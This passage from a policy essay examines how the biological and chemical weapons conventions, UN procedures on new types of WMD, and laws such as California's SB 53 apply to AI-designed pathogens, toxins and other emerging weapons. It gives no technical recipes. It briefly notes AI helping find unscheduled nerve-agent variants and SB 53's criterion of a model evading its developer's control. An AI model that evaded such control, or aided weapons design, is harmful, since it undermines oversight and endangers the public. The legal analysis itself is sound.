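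The BWC covers AI-designed pathogens, because it covers any microbe without a peaceful justification. The CWC covers AI-designed toxins, because it covers any chemical that harms people or animals, regardless of its origin. Someone could argue that a protein designed from scratch is not a toxin, since the OPCW describes toxins as toxic chemicals that living organisms produce and the protein may have no natural counterpart, but the CWC would cover a harmful protein even if it were not classed as a toxin.

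A wholly synthetic molecule that kills only crops comes closest to falling outside the existing treaties. The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical does not mention plants, and the BWC covers anti-plant agents only if they are biological agents or toxins. A government that used the molecule to starve people would still break humanitarian law, and might also break the Environmental Modification Convention. It is less clear whether the government could legally stockpile the molecule beforehand.

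Mirror bacteria would be microbial agents under the BWC, so no party could legally make them as weapons. The treaty does much less to prevent an escape from an ordinary laboratory, which is the more likely danger. It permits peaceful research. The 2006 declaration calls for laboratory safety and security but does not identify experiments that are too dangerous to do.

Sergei Batsanov, the Pugwash official, asked in 2020 whether the BWC would cover an attack on the immune system that made ordinary microbes deadly. The answer depends on the method. A virus that destroyed immune cells, as HIV does, would be a biological agent, and Article I does not require the agent itself to cause death. A drug like those that prevent the rejection of transplanted organs would instead be a chemical. Victims might die of pneumonia weeks later, so an attacker could claim that the bacteria had killed them. That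 is a poor defence, because the test under the CWC is whether a chemical *can* cause death through its effect on the body, and doctors know that suppressing immunity can do so.

An attacker could also weaken a population's immunity without releasing a biological or chemical agent. Hackers might falsify the temperature records of vaccine stores so that nurses unknowingly gave spoiled doses. Measles or polio might then spread much as it would after a biological attack, but neither the BWC nor the CWC would cover the intrusion. The combination of fields does expose a legal gap here, in the rules on cyberattacks.

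Attacks on satellites raise some of the same problems as attacks on power grids. GPS guides American weapons, but also ambulances and fishing boats, so an enemy that disabled it would have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Blowing up a satellite with a missile would be harder to justify than jamming it temporarily, because nobody could keep the debris away from neutral countries' spacecraft. In 2022 the UN General Assembly called for an end to destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, but the resolution was not binding, and governments may still build and store the missiles.

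### Can software be a banned weapon?

Both treaties ban some equipment as well as agents, but an AI design tool does not fit either definition well. The BWC bans equipment designed to use agents for hostile purposes, while a program that proposes a genome only helps to design the agent. The CWC's ban is narrower, covering equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the employment of chemical munitions and devices. A general chatbot falls outside this ban because its developers did not design it for chemical warfare, and a drug-discovery program is usually used long before anyone could use the chemical.

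Software that steered a drone over a city and timed the release of a nerve agent would come much closer to being covered. Someone would still have to establish that "equipment" includes software, which neither treaty settles.

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban activities as well as objects, so they can apply to how a government uses an AI model even if the model itself is not a banned weapon. A government that used a model to design a pathogen for war would be developing a biological weapon. The CWC also forbids "any military preparations to use chemical weapons", which presumably includes training a model to plan gas attacks. In both cases, the model would be evidence of the violation. But although the CWC requires a government to destroy its chemical shells, it does not clearly require it to delete the model.

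Helping another country or group to obtain the weapons is also illegal. The CWC forbids parties to assist "anyone" in any way with a banned activity. The relevant BWC article bans transferring agents, weapons and equipment to any recipient, but its wording on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. In their 2006 declaration, the parties said the article was broad enough to cover recipients at every level, including those within a country.

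If a government trained a model on secret nerve-agent data and gave it to an ally that wanted to make nerve agents, it would clearly be assisting that ally. At the other extreme, a company might publish the weights of a general model that most people used for homework or computer code, and two years later a terrorist on another continent might use it to help make a weapon. The company's government might have known nothing about this. If that counted as illegal assistance, publishing a chemistry textbook might too.

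The treaties are harder to apply when a company publishes an AI model after its own tests showed that the model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. The treaties bind the company's government rather than the company, though governments must prevent banned activities on their territory. If a government lets a company publish such a model, neither treaty specifies how much the government must have known for that to count as assistance.

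Article X of the BWC also gives parties a right to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The 2006 declaration warned them not to use the ban on transfers as an excuse to restrict peaceful trade, but it also called for export controls that authorise transfers only for permitted purposes. A government cannot ask everyone who downloads a file what they want it for, as it can with a named customer buying a fermenter.

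Resolution 1540 may offer a more practical basis for controlling models. It requires governments to control technology for designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons if a relevant treaty or national control list covers that technology, so a government could add certain models to its own list. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, then announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule exempted published weights, as export controls tend to exempt information that is already public. Such controls could therefore stop a company from selling a model to a foreign customer but still allow it to publish the model for anyone to use.

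Cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet to robots that run their experiments, raise a related problem. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the work of a temporary expert group, cites research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how these services can transfer physical materials and intangible technology. A customer in one country might have a chemical made in a second and delivered to a third without touching it. Both treaties require governments to act against violations on their own territory, so the second country would have to act even though the customer was abroad. Detecting the violation is harder, because someone in one of the three countries would have to recognise what the order was for.

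### Who would notice a violation?

The death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison in 2024 shows how little a legal ban can achieve by itself. In its August statement, the European Union said that five European governments had analysed samples from his remains and concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that chemists can make but does not occur naturally in Russia. Russia denies killing him.

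Epibatidine, first found in the skin of an Ecuadorian frog, is not on any CWC schedule. If the five governments are right that someone used it to kill, the killing happened even though the CWC banned that use as a chemical weapon and the BWC also covered epibatidine as a toxin.

The Soviet Union's violation of the BWC is an even worse precedent. It secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the treaty, even though it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia did not acknowledge it until 1992. The treaty gave foreign inspectors no right to visit the laboratories.

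António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, described the same weakness on 7 December 2026 in a video message to a meeting in Geneva. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports his complaint that the BWC lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and a way to verify compliance. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* quotes his warning that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". That warning is mainly about more people gaining access to an existing kind of weapon. He asked for institutions able to enforce the existing ban, not for a new definition of the weapon.

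Governments do have some ways to raise concerns about each other. They are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, although the 2006 declaration noted that only a limited number did so. They can ask each other for explanations or complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support, but only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can also investigate an alleged use of biological weapons. Such an investigation might establish who was responsible for an epidemic, but it would come too late to prevent it.

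Inspections would not fully solve the problem either. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a small laboratory may be able to remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. AI makes detection somewhat harder because the design stage may leave only computer files. But a large programme still needs staff, buildings and tests, and inspectors would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the Soviet one.

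#### The BWC working group

In 2022 the BWC's parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, more than two decades after talks on a binding protocol collapsed. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including verification, new science and international cooperation, and allows it to consider legally binding measures. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

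CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the group's August meeting. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened it by mentioning reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature. The delegates then spent much of the first day disagreeing over text they had already accepted in informal talks. Iran and Russia had objected at earlier sessions, and this time the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures in the text on verification.

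By the end of the week, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because even formal agreement to a paragraph was provisional, and failure to agree on the whole report would release every government from all of it. The remaining text also included some of the hardest disputes. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes progress on the planned science body but deep disagreement over transfer controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

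Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was still optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already privately wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thought the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but lacks the BWC's promises about sharing technology.

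The group began its last scheduled week of talks on 7 December 2026, the day of Guterres's message. If it succeeds, its recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027. Meyer wanted that conference to be able to put some measures into effect immediately, because the next is not due until 2032. Even if the group succeeds, there would be no inspectors soon, because the draft on verification mainly concerns what further discussions should cover.

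A scientific advisory body could start work earlier. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helped run two discussions during the August session on scientific tools for the BWC and the design of a lasting advisory mechanism (UNIDIR, 2026). Such a body could tell governments what AI design tools can do, which would help when diplomats disagree about whether a threat is real, but it would have no power to search laboratories.

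#### The OPCW and AI

The chemical treaty is in a much stronger position. The OPCW has about 500 staff, while the unit that supports the BWC has had only a handful. OPCW inspectors regularly visit chemical plants, and any party can request a surprise inspection of another, though none ever has. The OPCW also has a permanent scientific advisory board, and its director-general set up the expert group on AI as a temporary working group of that board. The group's 15 members worked through 2025 and made 16 recommendations in March 2026.

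Their report identifies a weakness in the inspection system. There may be thousands of variants of known chemical weapons that are similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. AI could also help someone find ways to make a known nerve agent from ingredients that are not on the schedules. These weapons would still be illegal, but they could be harder to detect. The group suggested that the OPCW use the same kinds of AI to find these gaps before others do. That seems sensible if the organisation can keep the results secret, since they would be very useful to anyone trying to evade its controls.

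The experts also recommended that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers, keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and monitor the spread of automated laboratories. If customers can have a chemical designed and made remotely, tracking who buys ingredients and equipment will give inspectors only some of the information they need.

The group also proposed warning signs for governments, including odd patterns of questions on chemistry platforms, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new ingredients without a clear commercial or research reason. Many honest chemists would show some of these signs, because drug discovery involves trying many new molecules quickly. Most of the evidence would be in private companies' records, and while OPCW inspectors can visit a declared factory under the treaty, they have no comparable right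 to read an AI company's logs.

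## What would change if governments called it a weapon of mass destruction?

Existing law does not fully cover cyberattacks or non-nuclear weapons in space, and governments could try to fill these gaps by recognising a new type of WMD. The UN has had a procedure for recognising new types since the late 1970s but has never named one. Naming one would create few legal duties.

### The Belarusian resolution

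Every three years Belarus introduces a resolution on new types of WMD in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the 2023 version, the Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament to watch for new types and, when necessary, to recommend negotiations on any it identified. The Assembly also called on governments to consider such recommendations favourably and at once.

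The resolution doesn't ban anything. The Conference would have to identify a weapon and recommend talks, diplomats would have to agree on a treaty, and governments would have to join it. A government that stayed out could go on building the weapon unless some other rule forbade it.

Few governments object. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts* records a 2023 vote of 180 to three, with Israel, Ukraine and the United States against and South Sudan abstaining. The First Committee had approved the text a few weeks earlier by 174 to three, also with one abstention.

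In early November 2026 the First Committee approved the latest version of Belarus's resolution with 177 votes in favour. SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD* lists China, Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the resolution's 20 co-authors. The article relies on the Belarusian foreign ministry and doesn't give the number of votes against. The full General Assembly has the final vote, and no count seems to be public yet, but in 2023 the committee and Assembly results were nearly the same.

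Of the three states that voted no in 2023, Reaching Critical Will lists only the United States as having explained its vote. American diplomats have long argued that new types of WMD are hypothetical, and that looking for them distracts governments from the weapons that exist. Ukraine may have objected less to the text than to its sponsor, Belarus, which had let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory the year before.

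The 177 governments voted to keep looking for new types of weapon, which places no burden on them. They did not vote on whether any technology had become such a weapon, so their votes do not show support for the claim about AI.

### Why the procedure has named nothing

The Conference on Disarmament needs consensus even to adopt its agenda and then its programme of work, which settles what members will negotiate. Its *Agenda for the 2026 session* (2026), dated 1 May, keeps item 5, which groups radiological weapons with new types of WMD. Members also agreed in that text to resume talks about reviewing the agenda.

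The last treaty the Conference negotiated was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. India blocked the final text, so supporters took it to the General Assembly. In 2009 members agreed on a programme of work, but Pakistan kept them from carrying it out because it objected to talks on banning the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs. It feared such a ban would make India's advantage permanent. In October 2023, during a First Committee debate on the proposed ban, Mexico regretted that the Conference had not fulfilled its mandate for decades, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Forwards Three Draft Resolutions on Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

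A proposal to negotiate on an AI weapon would need the consent of the same members, even though none of these disputes was about AI. Some of these members withhold consent on one subject to protect their position on another.

Radiological weapons show how hard it would be to negotiate a ban. The UN has classed them as weapons of mass destruction since 1948, and scientists understand how they work. In 2023 the General Assembly voted 164 to four, with 13 abstentions, to urge the Conference on Disarmament to start negotiations in 2024 on banning their use. North Korea, Iran, Russia and Syria voted against. The Conference has still not started. Russia supports a search for new weapons of mass destruction, although nobody has identified any. The United States promoted the radiological resolution but has opposed that search.

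Deadlock explains only part of the Conference's failure to name a new weapon of mass destruction. Even a Conference that worked well might have named nothing, because no candidate has clearly passed the 1948 test. Until one does, the American objection has some force. Governments can also act outside the Conference. A majority in the General Assembly could declare something a WMD, and willing countries could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did on landmines in 1997.

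### Which legal duties would follow?

Calling a weapon a WMD does not make it illegal. Nuclear weapons were the first item on the 1948 list, and nine countries have them. The label has legal effect only where a rule uses the term, and most of the important rules name specific weapons instead.

| Rule | What it covers | Would it extend to a newly named type? |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Nuclear weapons and other WMD in space | Yes, if the parties accept the label |
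| Seabed Treaty of 1971 | Nuclear weapons and other WMD on the seabed | Yes, if the parties accept the label |
| BWC and CWC | Biological and chemical weapons | No |
| Resolution 1540 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | No |
| US criminal statute on WMD | Its own list | No |

The Seabed Treaty bars its parties from placing WMD on or under the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. If they agreed that large drone swarms were WMD, the ban would cover those too. This could matter in practice, because DARPA began studying containers in 2013 that could lie in the deep ocean for years and then release drones. The treaty would still allow a government to keep half a million armed drones in a warehouse on land.

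If governments classed a malicious program as a WMD, storing a copy on a satellite would arguably violate the Outer Space Treaty, even though keeping an identical copy in an office would break no treaty.

The label could also make it easier to bring a case to the Security Council. In January 1992 the Council's members declared the spread of all WMD a threat to international peace and security. Under the UN Charter, the Council must find such a threat before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. But it can make that finding without the label, as it did over the Ebola epidemic in 2014, and any of the five permanent members can still use its veto.

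### Would the label build stigma?

An advocate might answer that the label is meant to make the weapon shameful, whatever the law says. There is good evidence that the category a weapon belongs to affects how governments react to killing. By the summer of 2013 more than 100,000 people had died in the Syrian civil war, nearly all from conventional weapons. A sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs that August killed 1,400 more by the US government's count, and fewer by other counts. The attack brought the United States close to air strikes, and within weeks Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention.

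Still, the horror of gas is older than the UN's definition. It grew out of the First World War and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, so we can learn little from the Syrian case about whether calling a computer program a "weapon of mass destruction" would have the same effect.

Campaigners have also created stigma without using the term "weapon of mass destruction". They won bans on landmines and cluster munitions largely by publicising what the weapons did to civilians, and more than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty. But stigma weakens when a government feels threatened. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left that treaty because they fear Russia. The campaign against autonomous weapons has taken a similar approach, demanding new law to keep humans in control of force. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that such a proposal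 can win nearly as many votes as the Belarusian one while being much clearer about its subject.

The label might even attract some buyers. Governments value nuclear weapons partly for prestige, and a weak government might want a weapon that the UN had ranked beside the atomic bomb. A terrorist group might want one for the same reason.

### War and nuclear retaliation

The American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 mainly by claiming that Iraq had WMD. Investigators later concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. *WMD in Iraq* (2004), a study by Joseph Cirincione and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, criticised officials for combining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons into a single threat. The three differed greatly in the danger they posed and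 in the evidence that Iraq had them. Because they shared one label, suspicions about old chemical weapons could support fears of a nuclear attack.

A broader category would give a government determined to fight more things to allege, though the label didn't cause the Iraq war and such a government can find other justifications. Claims about software would also be harder to disprove than claims about gas. Inspectors in Iraq could visit factories and count tanks of chemicals, but no inspector could show that a country had no copy of a program.

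Calling drone swarms WMD could also raise the risk of nuclear retaliation. Russia's nuclear doctrine, published in November 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy uses nuclear "or other" WMD against its territory, its allies or its forces abroad. A government that voted to call drone swarms WMD might give Russian officials an argument for answering a swarm with a nuclear weapon. The doctrine already allows a nuclear response to a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border, so the label would matter most for attacks on Russian troops in other countries.

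Britain has promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that obey the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2021 it reserved the right to review the promise if other WMD, or emerging technologies with a comparable impact, made that necessary. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review avoided the term "WMD" and allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians, infrastructure and nuclear command systems. The 2022 review used different words but kept the possibility open.

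These governments have thus kept the option to retaliate whether or not anyone calls the weapon used in the attack a WMD. The label's effect would be political, helping a leader argue that a nuclear response was proportionate because the UN had put the weapon in the same category as a nuclear bomb.

The threat of nuclear retaliation is a poor one to extend to new cases such as cyberattacks. Some strategists would see an advantage in doing so, because an attacker who fears nuclear retaliation might leave the power grid alone. But the threat deters only if people believe it, and few enemies would believe that a government would use nuclear weapons over a blackout that killed 90 people. Investigators may also need weeks to establish who was responsible, and retaliating on mistaken evidence would be catastrophic.

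### The cost of a wider term

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky wanted to abandon the category even for the weapons already in it. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (Arms Control Association, 1998), he argued that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differed too much in their effects and military uses to share a name. He feared that if the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter the other two, other countries would seek "a nuclear option" for the same purpose and undermine the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also saw hope that the ban on biological and chemical weapons might one day extend to nuclear ones.

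That hope is the best argument for keeping a common label, because the label marks the worst weapons as equally unacceptable. But the hope depends on people continuing to associate the term with horror. American prosecutors have applied the term to pressure-cooker bombs, and a president has applied it to fentanyl. If governments also applied it to computer programs that might black out a city for a day, the public would learn very little from an accusation of possessing WMD.

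A wide definition could also restrict useful technology. To stop nuclear proliferation, governments control the pumps, metals and machine tools used to make centrifuges. For an AI weapon, the equivalents would include computer chips, programming tools and laboratory robots. Hospitals, universities and factories need these, and a supplier afraid of breaking WMD controls may refuse to sell to customers in countries it knows little about.

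Many governments already resent such controls. In early December 2026 the General Assembly again adopted a Chinese resolution promoting cooperation on the peaceful uses of technology. China Radio International reported that the vote was overwhelming and that the Chinese foreign ministry used it to criticise "barriers" in science and technology. China has an obvious interest, since the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. China also co-sponsored the Belarusian resolution that autumn. A government can consistently oppose new weapons and defend trade in civilian technology, but it needs a way to tell the two apart, and nobody has a reliable one for software.

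### Remedies that need no new class

A standing scientific body could give diplomats a shared account of what the technologies can do. The OPCW has such a body for chemistry, and BWC members are negotiating one for biology, but neither would be responsible for studying an attack that also involved hacked hospitals or satellites. If the danger comes from combining the technologies, a scientific body would need to study them together. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has no mandate to cover military uses.

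Governments might accept wider monitoring more easily than a new category of weapon. In 2023 they adopted a resolution on the role of science and technology in international security without a vote, while the United States, Israel and Ukraine opposed the Belarusian text at the same session. UNIDIR could do much of the monitoring. It already follows developments in AI, cyber operations, space and biology, and keeps public databases of national policies on AI and cyber security. It can publish a warning without waiting for 65 governments to agree, but it cannot make anyone act on it and has no right to inspect a secret programme.

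AI companies are better placed to notice a dangerous new ability, because they can test a model before releasing it. Anthropic, for example, uses its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to decide which safeguards a model gets. OpenAI's framework similarly distinguishes between helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons and enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new threats. Such thresholds can take effect before anybody is hurt, and they apply whether or not the resulting weapon is of a new kind. Their weakness is that the company usually sets and marks the test itself, and loses money if the model fails.

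Legislators can make part of this compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk by the harm that a powerful AI model could materially contribute to in a single incident, namely death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several things:

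- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million, for which the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small.

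The law avoids much of the argument about classification. If an AI agent had caused the New York blackout of 2003 by hacking the grid on its own, the 90 deaths would have passed California's threshold, though Hiroshima killed far more people. If a human hacker had closely directed the agent throughout, the same attack would probably not have met the condition on cyberattacks. The Act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It regulates companies whose products might help someone kill, but does nothing about states that build weapons for their own armies, which the Belarusian resolution was meant to address.

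Governments can also regulate a particular dangerous use. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". That phrase avoids implying that nuclear weapons are acceptable if a person controls them. The resolution's supporters did not first have to agree on whether AI was a weapon.

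### Could something replace nuclear weapons?

The 1948 test is whether a new weapon can destroy as much as the old ones. In *Disarmament by Replacement*, Heather Williams (2026) asks instead whether it can do the same job. Williams directs a nuclear policy programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and sits on the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisory board. She argues that governments have often given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never ones they still valued. In her view, disarmament gets easier once something better makes the old weapon obsolete. Her examples include crossbows, cavalry, zeppelins and offensive biological weapons.

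Nuclear weapons deter enemies, bring prestige and can destroy deeply buried bunkers. Williams thinks advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents or something invented by a "helpful" AI agent might take over some of these functions. A world without nuclear weapons might then be no safer, because the replacements could be easier to use, less humane and further from human control.

The UN's procedure might miss an important change, such as a conventional missile that could reach a buried bunker. The missile might kill only the people inside, so it would not be a WMD, but a president who would never order a nuclear strike might well order an attack with this missile. If the bunker held another country's nuclear command, the attack could start a nuclear war.

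Synthetic biological agents look like a weaker candidate. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme in 1969 partly because the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. A modern agent would need to overcome the old disadvantages. Disease takes days to work, cannot destroy a bunker and may spread back to the attacker's own population. Such an agent might still appeal to a government that wanted a threat of last resort and couldn't build a nuclear bomb. An unknown weapon invented by AI is harder to assess, because there is nothing yet to compare with a nuclear weapon.

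Williams wants governments to include possible successors in nuclear disarmament talks. She suggests that the United States raise them in the P5 process, a standing dialogue among the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises, and build closer relations with the private companies developing the technology. The five governments could discuss a new missile or an AI system without first deciding whether it was a WMD. They would still have to agree to talk about it, and the NPT review conference in spring 2026 ended without consensus for the third time in a row.
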